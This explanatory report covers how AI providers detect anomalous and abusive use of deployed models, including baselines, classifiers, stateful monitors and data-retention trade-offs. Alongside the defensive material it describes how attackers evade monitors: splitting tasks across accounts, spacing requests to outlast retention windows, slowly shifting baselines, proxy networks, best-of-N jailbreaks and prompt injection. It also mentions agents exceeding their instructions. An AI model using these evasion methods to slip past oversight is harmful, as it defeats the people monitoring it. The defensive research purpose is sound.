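# Detecting anomalies in how deployed AI models are used

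## What counts as an anomaly in the use of an AI model

Anomaly detection is the search for events that don't fit a description of what normally happens. Banks use it to find card fraud, and network administrators use it to find intruders. A company that runs an AI model for the public (a provider) can apply it to records of how people use the model. The search may reveal stolen accounts, fraud, attempts to copy the model, or agents that go beyond their instructions. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps.

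Detecting anomalies can help providers catch misuse. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, scams and biological misuse. People who run such operations have an incentive to make each request look ordinary, so a provider that reads requests one at a time will miss some of these operations.

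### What a provider can see

"Usage data" means the content, tool calls and metadata that using a model produces. The content is the text of the prompts and the model's outputs. Tool calls are the model's requests to run a search, open a file, execute code or send an email, along with the results that come back. Metadata is information about the request, such as which account sent it, when and from what internet address, how much that account has sent before, and who pays the bill.

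Companies distinguish between these in different ways. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its abuse monitoring logs may contain prompts and responses, as well as metadata derived from them, such as the results of automated content checks. Account details, usage statistics and billing information are classed separately as "system data", which contains no customer content. The distinction matters for customers with zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not keep their prompts and outputs after processing them. OpenAI's version excludes customer content from the monitoring logs, but that exclusion does not cover request counts, because they are not customer content.

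The provider sees only part of what happens in a tool call. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, describe the usual sequence. A client program sends the model the user's prompt and a list of available tools, the model replies with a plan of tool calls, and the client runs the tools and passes the results back for a final answer. If the client runs on the customer's own computer, the provider sees the instruction to delete a folder and perhaps a message that the folder is gone, but not the deletion itself.

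### Describing normal use, or describing misuse

Most of the vocabulary for anomaly detection comes from computer security and predates language models. The 2007 *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines anomaly-based detection as comparing observed events with a definition of normal activity to identify significant deviations. The definition of normal activity is called a "profile" in the guide and a "baseline" in this report. Software builds the baseline by recording typical activity over a training period, usually days but sometimes weeks. In one of NIST's examples, web traffic averages 13% of a network's bandwidth during working hours, and an administrator gets an alert when the share rises well above that.

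The same method works for an account on an AI service. In an invented example, an account averages 2,000 requests per working day over a month, with a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) of 150. A provider that flags anything more than three standard deviations from the average would flag a day with more than 2,450 requests or fewer than 1,550. Calling activity an anomaly means only that it departs from the baseline by more than a set amount.

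So whether something is an anomaly depends partly on the provider's choices. A day with 2,400 requests is normal in this example, but it would be an anomaly if the provider had set the threshold at two standard deviations. The provider also has to choose which features of use to measure, because a baseline of daily volume won't reveal that the account has switched from translating manuals to writing malicious software if it still makes 2,000 requests a day. Microsoft's description of Sentinel, a security-monitoring product, lists several features for AI services: the normal number of requests per user, the typical pattern of requests per application, the expected geographic locations and the standard pattern of model use.

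Signature-based detection flags anything that matches a signature, which is a pattern corresponding to a known threat. NIST gives the example of an email attachment with the filename "freepics.exe", which marks a known piece of malware. The method is simple and very effective against known threats, but an attacker can evade this signature by renaming the file "freepics2.exe". Anomaly detection can catch unknown threats, since a newly infected computer will probably start sending far more email than before, whatever the malware is called. According to NIST, however, it also produces many false alarms and alerts that analysts find hard to explain. A deviation from a statistical profile may have many causes, so the alert doesn't identify the threat as a signature match does.

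Both methods carry over to language models, and Zhang and colleagues propose checks of each kind. One check searches prompts for suspicious phrases, such as an instruction to ignore previous rules, and is effectively a signature. Another uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. A group of conversations whose embeddings lie close together is called a cluster. Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring how far a new prompt's embedding lies from those of past harmless prompts, for instance by straight-line distance, and treating a large distance as a warning. Their example is an attacker who avoids every blocked word by asking for a scene in a novel in which a character enters a restricted room without the original key. The distance would probably not be large in that case, because many novelists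 want help with burglary scenes and their harmless prompts would lie close by.

Some of the security literature calls signature-based detection "misuse detection". NIST avoids the phrase because it wrongly implies that only signatures can find misuse. In this report, misuse means harmful or forbidden use, however the provider finds it.

### Three levels of comparison

A provider can compare an account with its own past activity or with other accounts. It can also compare a group of accounts, or a topic, with all traffic. Activity that looks normal in one comparison may stand out in another.

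The simplest comparison is between an account and its own past. In January 2026 a customer of Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, found that usage and bills in its development and testing environments had risen suddenly. Modipalli (2026), in *Need help in identifying sudden spike in usage*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, reported that the customer had used its own system logs to rule out its application as the source. The team suspected intruders, replaced its access keys and later deleted them. The post does not establish who sent the traffic, but the account's history was enough to show that its usage had changed.

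Comparing an account with its own history does not help detect misuse that began when the account opened. Anthropic has pointed out that a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing a user interface or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. An account that has run a click farm since it opened shows no change in behavior, but it may still stand out from other accounts that let Claude operate a computer if, unlike them, it clicks on advertisements all night. A new account has almost no history, so it can only be compared with others.

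The best documented example at the group level is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely do this with their own models, but here the word refers to distilling another company's model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes three such campaigns to the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, with over 16 million exchanges through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. Usage surely varied a good deal between accounts, but many legitimate businesses send more than that in a day.

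The prompts were no more conspicuous than the volumes. Anthropic gives an example, similar to prompts it had observed, that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its insights with complete and transparent reasoning, which anyone might write. The campaigns were noticeable because variations on such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability. Anthropic also found evidence of coordination in the metadata, including shared payment methods and synchronised timing among the accounts it traced to DeepSeek. This is a company's own account of what its competitors did, and it gives no figure for legitimate customers whom the same tools flagged by mistake.

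An anomaly can also be defined by topic instead of by group. If questions about one model of industrial controller suddenly became ten times as common, that would be an anomaly in the traffic as a whole, even if no account had asked more than twice.

### Why an anomaly is not yet misuse

Suppose a company spends three months building a customer-service chatbot on a provider's model, sending a few dozen test requests a day, and then opens it to the public. Its traffic rises a thousandfold overnight, with requests at odd hours and on subjects new to the account. A thief who stole the company's access key might cause a similar change in traffic. Modipalli's team could tell that the traffic was not its own by checking its application's logs, but a provider often has no such logs.

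Anomaly detection regularly flags innocent activity of this sort. NIST describes a maintenance job that transfers large files once a month. If the training period misses it, the job triggers an alert when it next runs. The Alan Turing Institute's *API Usage Pattern Monitoring*, an entry on monitoring traffic to a model through its programming interface (API), notes more generally that a baseline may not capture the full diversity of legitimate use. People use general-purpose models for many different purposes, and a rare purpose is not suspicious in itself, so a flag only gives an investigator a place to start looking.

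Misuse is not always anomalous, and missing it is worse than a false alarm because nobody gets an alert. It may be too small to affect the statistics, like one fraudulent email among thousands of business emails. If it is present while the software is still learning what is normal, it becomes part of the baseline. NIST also warns that when a baseline updates continually, an attacker can start with a little malicious activity and increase it slowly enough that the system treats each step as normal. Attackers can also hide misuse among other people's requests. Anthropic describes one proxy network, a service that resells access to models, which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests to make detection harder. Finally, some misuse may be common. If a great many people use a model to write fake product reviews, a search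 for departures from normal use will not find those reviews, because they are statistically normal.

Anomalies and misuse overlap only in part, so anyone who builds or judges a monitor (an automated system that reads usage data and scores or flags it) has to ask how large the overlap is. The base rate is the share of all activity that is misuse. Recall is the share of misuse that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless activity that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are misuse. When the base rate is very low, precision can be low even if the false positive rate is small. Recall and the false positive rate tend to rise together, since NIST observes that changing settings to let less malicious activity through usually raises more false alarms.

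Published figures for these quantities should be compared with care because they may count different units. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) count an attack campaign as caught when their system denies any one of its harmful requests, but they compute the false positive rate over individual harmless conversations. Both choices are reasonable, though a system with 80% recall by this definition could still let most of the harmful requests through.

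### Beside refusal training and per-request classifiers

Two other safeguards act earlier than anomaly detection usually can. The first is refusal training, in which the provider trains the model to decline harmful requests. It needs no stored records and can stop harm before the model produces any output. But whether the model refuses depends on what is in the conversation. A well-made jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the training) may defeat it, and so may a harmful request that would be proper from most people who could have sent it.

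The other safeguard is the per-request classifier, a monitor that judges each request or conversation separately. Anthropic runs several at once alongside conversations with Claude and combines them with human review. Each is a version of Claude set up to detect a specific type of policy violation in real time. Such a classifier can catch a harmful answer that a jailbreak has extracted from the model. It is much more flexible than a list of forbidden filenames because it can recognise a harmful request in wording that nobody has used before. But it still counts as a signature method rather than a baseline method, because someone has to specify in advance which violations it should detect.

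A classifier that reads one conversation at a time misses anything that is visible only across several conversations. Brown and colleagues study distributed misuse, in which a harmful task is split over several sessions or accounts so that each part looks ordinary. One session might ask an agent to map a computer system and another to check whether some credentials work, and a system administrator could have sent either request. A better classifier will not solve this, because the text it receives does not contain the evidence. NIST recorded the same limitation in signature-based tools, which do not store earlier requests and so cannot detect an attack made up of several events when no single event clearly indicates an attack.

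The remedy is a stateful monitor, which uses evidence kept from earlier requests, sessions or accounts to judge new ones. A monitor can be anomaly-based without being stateful, or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues' distance score looks for anomalies in a single prompt and needs no record of what the same user did before. A monitor that suspends any account after five jailbreak attempts in a day keeps such a record but doesn't compare it with a baseline of normal use. Microsoft's abuse monitoring for Azure OpenAI similarly adds a record of past behavior to classifiers. The classifiers first rate the harmfulness of individual prompts and outputs. Another component then scores each customer by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the conduct looks intentional, as repeated jailbreak attempts do. Microsoft takes action only after an automated or human review.

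Most of the anomalies that matter to a provider, however, can only be detected with a record of earlier requests, which takes time to build up. The people running a campaign of 10,000 requests have usually obtained some of what they wanted before the pattern is clear. If someone instead opens an account, asks one question about nerve agents and leaves, the account has no history, no links to other accounts and negligible volume. If the model answers and the classifier lets the answer through, anomaly detection will probably miss it too, unless the subject is rare enough across all traffic for one question to stand out.

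## Why detection needs data from real users

A record of earlier requests does not have to come from customers. A provider could pay testers to use the model, simulate users with another model, or download a public collection of chatbot conversations. Each of these would raise fewer privacy problems than keeping what real people typed. The argument that such substitutes are not enough has five premises:

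1. An anomaly exists only relative to a baseline.
2. Nobody can know what normal use of a general-purpose model looks like before people use it.
3. Normal use changes as new models, products and users arrive.
4. Rare misuse appears only in a very large volume of traffic.
5. Patterns that span several sessions exist only in records that somebody can link.

Most of these claims are true only with qualifications, which matter to anyone deciding how much data a monitor needs.

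### Where a baseline can come from

The first premise is true by definition, but the baseline doesn't have to come from recorded traffic. Suppose an airline builds an assistant that can search for flights and change reservations. Its developers can write down everything the assistant should do, so a request for help with organic chemistry would be an anomaly even before any traffic had been recorded. A written baseline even has an advantage over one learned from traffic, because it can't absorb misuse that was already under way when recording started.

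This doesn't work for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all its legitimate uses. The provider has to find out how people use it.

### What providers did not foresee

Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a tool of the same name that sorts conversations into topics and summarizes them for analysts. In a sample of a million conversations on claude.ai, building web and mobile applications accounted for over 10%, education for more than 7%, and business strategy and operations for nearly 6%. Anthropic could probably have predicted these large categories without the data, but the tool also found thousands of smaller topics, such as dream interpretation and hints for crossword puzzles. The company's harm classifiers sometimes wrongly flagged unexpected uses, such as questions about combat statistics in the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons and job seekers' requests for advice on their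 own résumés.

Misuse was hard to foresee as well. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) looks back on the period after June 2020, when the company first gave outside developers access to GPT-3. OpenAI had paid particular attention to influence operations. It had designed its guidelines and detection systems around the risks it anticipated, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its programming model. It then stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam promoting dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these uses, and had not expected others to be so common.

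This is good evidence that a provider's list of dangers will be incomplete. It is weaker evidence about which dangers are common, because OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected, and a competent influence operation is harder to detect than a spammer. The post also gives no figures for each kind of misuse. The original fears were not mistaken, since the operations that Anthropic reported disrupting in 2026 included both hacking and influence campaigns.

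The premise is weaker when a company already has data from users of its earlier models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OpenAI could use conversations with one model to predict how often the next would misbehave. The researchers took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. After the release, they compared the predicted rates of misbehavior with the real ones. For GPT-5.4, the worst prediction was too low by a factor of 21, but most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the production system. If the simulation had reproduced that system perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

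So the users of one chat model are a fair guide to the users of the next. This helps a provider that already has customers, but it still relies on data from real users. Williams and colleagues also warn against assuming that the similarity would hold after a sudden change in what models can do.

### How fast normal use changes

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) measured how use of Microsoft's Bing Copilot changed between April and September 2024. Simple factual queries fell from 62.4% of tasks in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. The average number of user messages per conversation grew by about half. A monitor still using April's baseline in September would have been comparing users with an outdated pattern of use.

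Individual users hardly changed, however. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 of them and found that they changed roughly a third as much over their time on the service as the population did. The population changed mainly because later arrivals had different habits from earlier ones. This suggests that a monitor can rely on an account's own history for months but needs to update its baseline for new accounts often. The finding concerns averages over broad categories of task, though, and Hicke and Tomlinson note that changes in opposite directions by different users would cancel out. It also comes from a consumer chatbot, so it may not hold for business accounts.

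New features can also change how people use a model. When Anthropic launched a feature that let Claude operate a computer, it used Clio to look for harms that its safety tests might have missed, although it doesn't name any that it found. At OpenAI, Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehavior often varied more during a model's time in service than between that model and the next. Updates to the system prompt (the standing instructions for each conversation) may explain some of that variation. Williams and colleagues suggest that the most recent traffic may be the best basis for prediction, which is a reason not to rely on a baseline collected only once.

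### How much traffic it takes to see something rare

Suppose one session in a million involves a certain kind of misuse. If *p* is the probability that any one session involves it, and sessions are independent, the probability of seeing no case in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, that probability has to fall to 0.05:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

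The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. If *p* is one in a million, *n* is about three million sessions. One million sessions would give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one case. Williams and colleagues say the same of their own method, noting that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of it appearing at least once is about 10%.

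Three million is an optimistic figure because it assumes that the monitor detects every case in the records. If it detects only half, the figure doubles to six million sessions. The estimate also assumes that cases are independent, but misuse tends to arrive in campaigns. If the one-in-a-million sessions come in bursts of 100 from a single operation, a new operation begins only once in 100 million sessions. A provider that monitors all its traffic then needs about 300 million sessions for a 95% chance of seeing an operation, although it will have a hundred opportunities to notice each one.

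Providers should use red teams (people who attack a system to test it) to prepare for the dangers they already know about. A red team can write an example of a rare misuse in an afternoon, so providers don't have to wait for one to occur. But as Anthropic points out, red teaming and evaluations depend on knowing in advance what to look for. For example, OpenAI's testers could have written spam for dubious medicines in 2020 if it had occurred to them that this would matter.

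A targeted search can reduce how much data people have to read, but it still needs traffic from real users to search. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) describes how OpenAI developed its content classifier. The researchers began with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. A first version of the classifier then scored 500,000 samples of production traffic, and an active-learning procedure used the scores to choose which samples people should label next. About 40% of the chosen samples contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of samples chosen at random, so people had to read about a twelfth as much to find the same number of examples. But the classifier first had to score all 500,000 samples from real users.

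### Why the records have to be linked

In late September 2024, Anthropic used Clio to identify a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search-engine results. The accounts used similarly structured prompts, but no individual conversation broke the company's rules. Anthropic could not have found the network if it had judged each conversation separately and then deleted it.

A monitor can link records without a name or an account number. Brown and colleagues designed theirs to compare what requests are about, so it can group requests from accounts with no visible connection. It still has to hold evidence from all those accounts in one place.

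Researchers can simulate linked accounts, so this premise does not by itself require real users. But simulations are likely to leave out innocent coordination. Two hundred students may paste the same assignment into a chatbot on the same evening, and the employees of a large company may all start from the same template. Without examples of such groups, a monitor cannot learn to tell them from a spam network.

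### Public collections of conversations

Researchers without access to a provider's logs often use two public collections of about a million conversations each. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains conversations with 25 models, gathered between April and August 2023 on a free website where people could chat with one model or compare two side by side. The site attracted visitors by publishing rankings of popular models. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,039,785 conversations collected between April 2023 and May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, if they agreed to the publication of their conversations.

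Both collections contain real requests, but not from a provider's ordinary customers. Zheng and colleagues say that most of their users were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the same conversations as evaluation sessions and finds that adversarial and explicit prompts are concentrated near the start. A monitor that used these conversations as its baseline would treat trying to break the model as a normal way to begin. WildChat has a different bias. Zhao and colleagues suspect that its anonymity attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site that required registration.

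The two collections also differ. When Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation classifier on both, it flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat and 3.08% in a small sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring the two collections, reports a distinct group of conversations about writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and another about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A run of chemistry questions might therefore look ordinary compared with LMSYS-Chat-1M but unusual compared with WildChat.

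Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with private logs from Bing Copilot. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In the subjects people discussed, WildChat's divergence from Copilot was 0.28 for people who used Copilot on ten days or fewer and 0.19 for those who used it on 26 days or more. WildChat users are thus closer to Copilot's most active users than to its least active ones, but they still differ noticeably from both.

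For anomaly detection, the lack of account histories is a more serious problem than the choice of users. Neither site required an account. LMSYS-Chat-1M records the model, language and moderation result for each conversation, but nothing that identifies the user. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) does not use the dataset, partly because its metadata is limited. WildChat includes a scrambled version (a hash) of each internet address, which can link some conversations, but one person may use several addresses, and several people may share one. Hicke and Tomlinson used a larger, later release of WildChat, and after cleaning they had 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses. That is about 1.4 conversations per address, far too few for a baseline of anyone's normal behavior.

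When cleaning the data, Hicke and Tomlinson removed addresses with more than 161 conversations because these probably belonged to shared networks. That was sensible for a study of individual habits, but a provider looking for stolen accounts or distillation would want to examine those addresses. They also found enormous spikes late in the collection, caused by large numbers of prompts that followed identical templates for tasks such as translation. Zheng and colleagues had noticed similar batches in their own data and suspected that scripts had sent them. The tasks look harmless, so a shared template is poor evidence of a malicious campaign.

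Public data can still be useful for questions about single conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated their predictions with WildChat in place of OpenAI's recent traffic, and the average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, even though the WildChat conversations were up to three years old. But they were estimating how often a model gives a certain kind of bad reply, which doesn't require account histories. They also caution that nobody has shown a similar result for agents, and public chatbot conversations contain little that resembles an agent making hundreds of tool calls.

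### Simulated traffic and red-team transcripts

Researchers can produce agent sessions artificially. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built a set of about 6,200 transcripts in which users or compromised tools lead an agent into harm. A language model wrote both the agent's replies and the results of its tool calls for much of the set. One part contains 582 harmful sessions and 583 harmless ones, a mixture that is convenient for comparing monitors but does not reflect a real base rate. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge this and report recall at a false positive rate below 10%, so that the mixture does not affect the score. At a provider with a million harmless conversations a day, a rate of 10% would mean 100,000 false alarms a day. Pramod and colleagues also expect benchmark results to overestimate safety, because real attackers can be more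 inventive than the benchmark's designers.

A less obvious weakness of test data is that it is easy to distinguish from real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as evaluations or ordinary use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the sessions in every group of traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. The model relied largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. If a developer trains a monitor on red-team transcripts as examples of misuse and on real traffic as examples of normal use, the monitor may learn to recognise the style of a test. It would then score well on tests but miss criminals who write like ordinary users. In 2022, OpenAI noted a related problem with academic datasets, whose prompts often differed in style from those of real users.

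Simulating an agent's surroundings is harder than simulating its conversation. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how a company used simulated customers to screen new versions of its customer-service agents. The simulation ran 100 sessions in under ten minutes and caught failed tool calls. But the developers replaced every tool that could change anything with one that returned an invented response, so they could not test anything that persists between sessions, or the side effects through which an agent that exceeds its instructions does damage.

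Simulation can become much more realistic, but in one study it did so by drawing on detailed records of real use. Williams and colleagues worked with about 120,000 coding sessions from OpenAI's own employees and used a language model to imitate the tools' responses. Another model was then given pairs of real and simulated continuations and asked to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. After several improvements the figure reached 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. The improvements included giving the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and a database of responses from other sessions.

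### Detectors built without private logs

Brown and colleagues developed a monitor for distributed misuse without any provider's logs. They staged the attacks themselves and hid them among harmless sessions from public collections of coding and web-browsing tasks. Their monitor caught more attacks than one that judged each session separately, which suggests that data from real users is not indispensable.

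The objection is correct about the design of detectors. Researchers can invent a method for grouping related requests, and show that it finds evidence a per-request classifier cannot detect, without private logs. But such a test can't establish how well the method performs on live traffic. Brown and colleagues mixed in at most 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and their monitor's advantage was already shrinking as they added harmless traffic. If the true rate were one in a million, harmful conversations would have been about 10,000 times as common in their test as in reality. They also measured their false positive rate on a particular set of public tasks, while a real provider also serves security consultants who break into systems with the owner's permission and computer science students learning to do so.

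Anthropic's experience with its own classifiers suggests how much testing can miss. The company compared the classifiers' judgments with Clio's on live conversations and found that they broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups of conversations. But the classifiers sometimes missed forbidden content when a user asked Claude to translate it. Somebody could have tested for this in advance, as they could have for the combat statistics and the résumés, but the errors were found in real traffic.

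A provider can therefore build a first version of a monitor from public and synthetic data, as OpenAI did with its content classifier. But it needs real traffic to learn what normal use is, to find out how often the monitor is wrong, and to discover misuse that nobody had thought to simulate. Needing this traffic doesn't settle how much of it the provider should keep or who may read it.

### Techniques that need no usage data

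Several safeguards, including refusal training and classifiers that apply a written policy, work from the first day because they need no record of past use. Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard 4 and the Qwen team's Qwen3Guard, are classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe under such a policy. However, they may miss a danger that the policy leaves out. For example, the guard models that Pramod and colleagues tested had no category for prompt injection, in which a malicious instruction reaches an agent through an email or a web page.

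A monitor does not always need a baseline to catch such an attack. Pramod and colleagues compared monitors by the probability that a randomly chosen harmful session would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. On prompt injection, monitors that judged the content of the conversation reached only 0.52, while those that judged the agent's actions reached 0.99 without access to anyone's usage history. These benchmark results have the weaknesses already described, but they suggest that a provider should try examining an agent's actions carefully before collecting more data about its users.

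Signatures can also come from outside the provider's logs. Zhao and colleagues found that many of the jailbreaks in WildChat were exact copies of prompts circulating online. One appeared 3,903 times, from 211 IP addresses. A provider could have collected such prompts from public forums and blocked them without studying its own customers, though this might stop working once someone changed the wording.

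Limits on use, such as quotas and rate limits, require even less information, because they need only a running count for each account. They cap the damage that a thief or spammer can do before anyone notices. But it is easy to limit the wrong thing. OpenAI once capped the length of GPT-3's outputs because the influence operations it knew of had involved people writing long misleading articles. It discovered that the cap had little effect on policy violations only after it ran a pilot of longer outputs with a small number of customers. OpenAI came to believe that the greater risk might be short posts that amplify misleading content, which a cap on length doesn't stop.

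## Deciding what to record, how long to keep it and who may read it

A provider that monitors real traffic must choose which fields to record, how long to keep them, where to store them, and who or what may read them. Each choice allows some kinds of detection and rules out others. The table compares four common arrangements.

| Arrangement | What a monitor can detect | What it is likely to miss |
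|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | Jumps in volume, new locations, payment methods shared between accounts | A change in what the requests are about |
| Content scanned and discarded | Any single request that a classifier recognises as harmful | A harmful task split over several requests |
| Content kept by the provider for 30 days | Related requests within 30 days, including requests from different accounts | Campaigns slow enough to outlast the records |
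| Content kept by the customer, scanned by the provider's software | Related requests within that customer's traffic | Links between customers, unless the software can compare their records |

A provider can keep different types of records for different lengths of time. It might delete ordinary conversations immediately, keep flagged ones for two years, and keep counts of requests for as long as the account exists.

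### Which fields to record

Metadata reveals little about what a customer is working on, and providers keep some of it even under ZDR. Anthropic's developer documentation page *API and data retention* lists usage statistics from Claude Code, its programming agent, as an exception if the customer has turned on metrics logging. Metadata is enough to catch someone who steals a key and multiplies the account's traffic tenfold, but probably not someone who uses the key sparingly, during office hours, for a different kind of work from the customer's.

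Recording an ID for each end user makes misuse much easier to trace. A business that builds a chatbot on Claude may send all its users' requests through one account, so one user's forty jailbreak attempts are mixed with thousands of innocent requests. Anthropic lets the business attach a user ID to each request, which helps Anthropic pinpoint violations, and asks the business to hash the IDs first. The same name always produces the same hash, so Anthropic can count one user's attempts without learning who the user is. However, the ID is optional, and a dishonest business could invent a new one for every request.

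A provider can also keep its software's assessment of a conversation and delete the conversation itself. Stored scores are enough for a rule such as Microsoft's, which is based on how often a customer's prompts have been harmful. But a provider can't use them to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the software did the scoring. Suppose it learns in October that an ordinary-looking prompt about data analysis belonged to a distillation campaign. If it kept the text of September's prompts, it can search them for variations. Harmfulness scores alone wouldn't help it find them, because the campaign's prompts would have scored close to zero, like almost all the others.

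Storing a hash of each prompt would let the provider find exact copies later but not variations, because changing one letter changes the whole hash. Embeddings would find variations too, but only because they preserve much of the prompt's meaning, so storing them is a privacy risk even if the prompts themselves aren't kept.

### How long to keep content

Suppose a monitor raises an alert when one account sends five related requests within *W* days. Five evenly spaced requests have four gaps, so an attacker who leaves more than *W*/4 days between requests never triggers the alert. If *W* is 30, the attacker has to wait more than 7.5 days between requests, and sending 100 requests eight days apart takes 792 days. If *W* is seven, the attacker can send a request every two days and finish in 198 days. If *W* is 90, the gap has to be about 23 days, and the 100 requests take more than six years.

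So a longer window slows an attacker down, but the benefit grows gradually, with no jump at day 30. The calculation also assumes the attacker uses one account. An attacker with 25 accounts that the monitor can't link could send four requests from each and finish in an afternoon, however long the window is. Linking the accounts would do more to stop this attacker than keeping the records longer.

The retention period also affects baselines. If a customer's largest job runs on the first of each month, a monitor with 30 days of records will have no example of it when the job runs on February 1, because the last run was 31 days earlier. The provider can avoid the resulting false alarm by keeping daily totals after it deletes the text. But an investigator who hears about an operation six weeks after it began can read the first prompts only if the provider still has the text.

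A single company keeps different records for different lengths of time. OpenAI keeps its abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years, even if the customer has zero data retention (ZDR). Some of the records that business customers can retrieve through Anthropic's Compliance API, including transcripts of Claude Code sessions on employees' own machines, are kept for six years by default.

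### Where to store it and who may read it

A provider that holds all its customers' content can compare one account with another. If each customer holds its own, the provider needs software that can open several customers' records and combine the results. Comparing accounts matters little for detecting a stolen key, since the evidence is all in one customer's traffic, but it would matter a great deal for detecting a distillation campaign like those Anthropic described, which ran through thousands of accounts.

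The possible readers are the provider's software, the provider's staff, the staff of any cloud company in between, and the customer. Software can flag conversations on its own, but somebody has to read the flagged ones to find out how often it is wrong. Anthropic found its classifiers' mistakes about résumés by studying live conversations. A provider whose staff can't see content would have to rely on customers to report such mistakes.

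Until 2026, business customers generally had two options: the provider kept their content for a while, or it scanned each request and then discarded it under zero data retention (ZDR). That changed when Anthropic decided that ZDR was unsafe for its most capable models.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required all prompts and outputs from "Mythos-class" models to be kept for 30 days, on every platform that offers them. The class includes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which share the same underlying model, though Fable has additional safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. The new rule made no difference to consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. It affected organizations with zero data retention (ZDR), including those that used Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon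 or Google. In those cases, the retained data stayed with the cloud company.

An organization with ZDR could switch on retention for one workspace, a subdivision of its account, and keep ZDR for the others. If a workspace without retention sends a request to Fable 5, the system returns an error.

Anthropic justified the rule with examples of attacks that span many requests. One is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Anthropic also mentioned government espionage and data extortion campaigns. These examples support keeping some records, but not all for the same length of time. Hundreds of automated variations would probably arrive within hours, so a few days of records should be enough to catch them, and a running count of near misses might work without storing any text. An espionage campaign may last for months,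 so detecting it may require keeping records longer.

Under the policy, none of Anthropic's staff can read the retained conversations by default. A small set of approved reviewers may do so through a controlled process, for example when an automated system has flagged the content for potential harm. A tamper-proof log records every access, and the reviewers can't suppress it. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days, unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. These controls look strong, but customers have to take most of them on trust. Anthropic offers eligible organizations audit logs and their own encryption keys, which would let them check some of these controls.

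### What customers objected to

Metz reports in Bloomberg's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic had acknowledged the policy would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. Customers complained on social media. According to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, they remained unhappy even after Anthropic said it would not impose the same requirement on the latest version of Opus, another of its models.

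Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the fullest account of the objections. It reports that companies generally accepted the case for monitoring but had trouble with data storage, because adding another company that holds sensitive data meant notifying all their own customers, revising contracts, and satisfying internal rules on storage and audits. They also cared who would read a flagged conversation. Many have rules on who may see privileged legal material, inside information about companies, or drug safety reports, and they have staff trained and cleared to see it.

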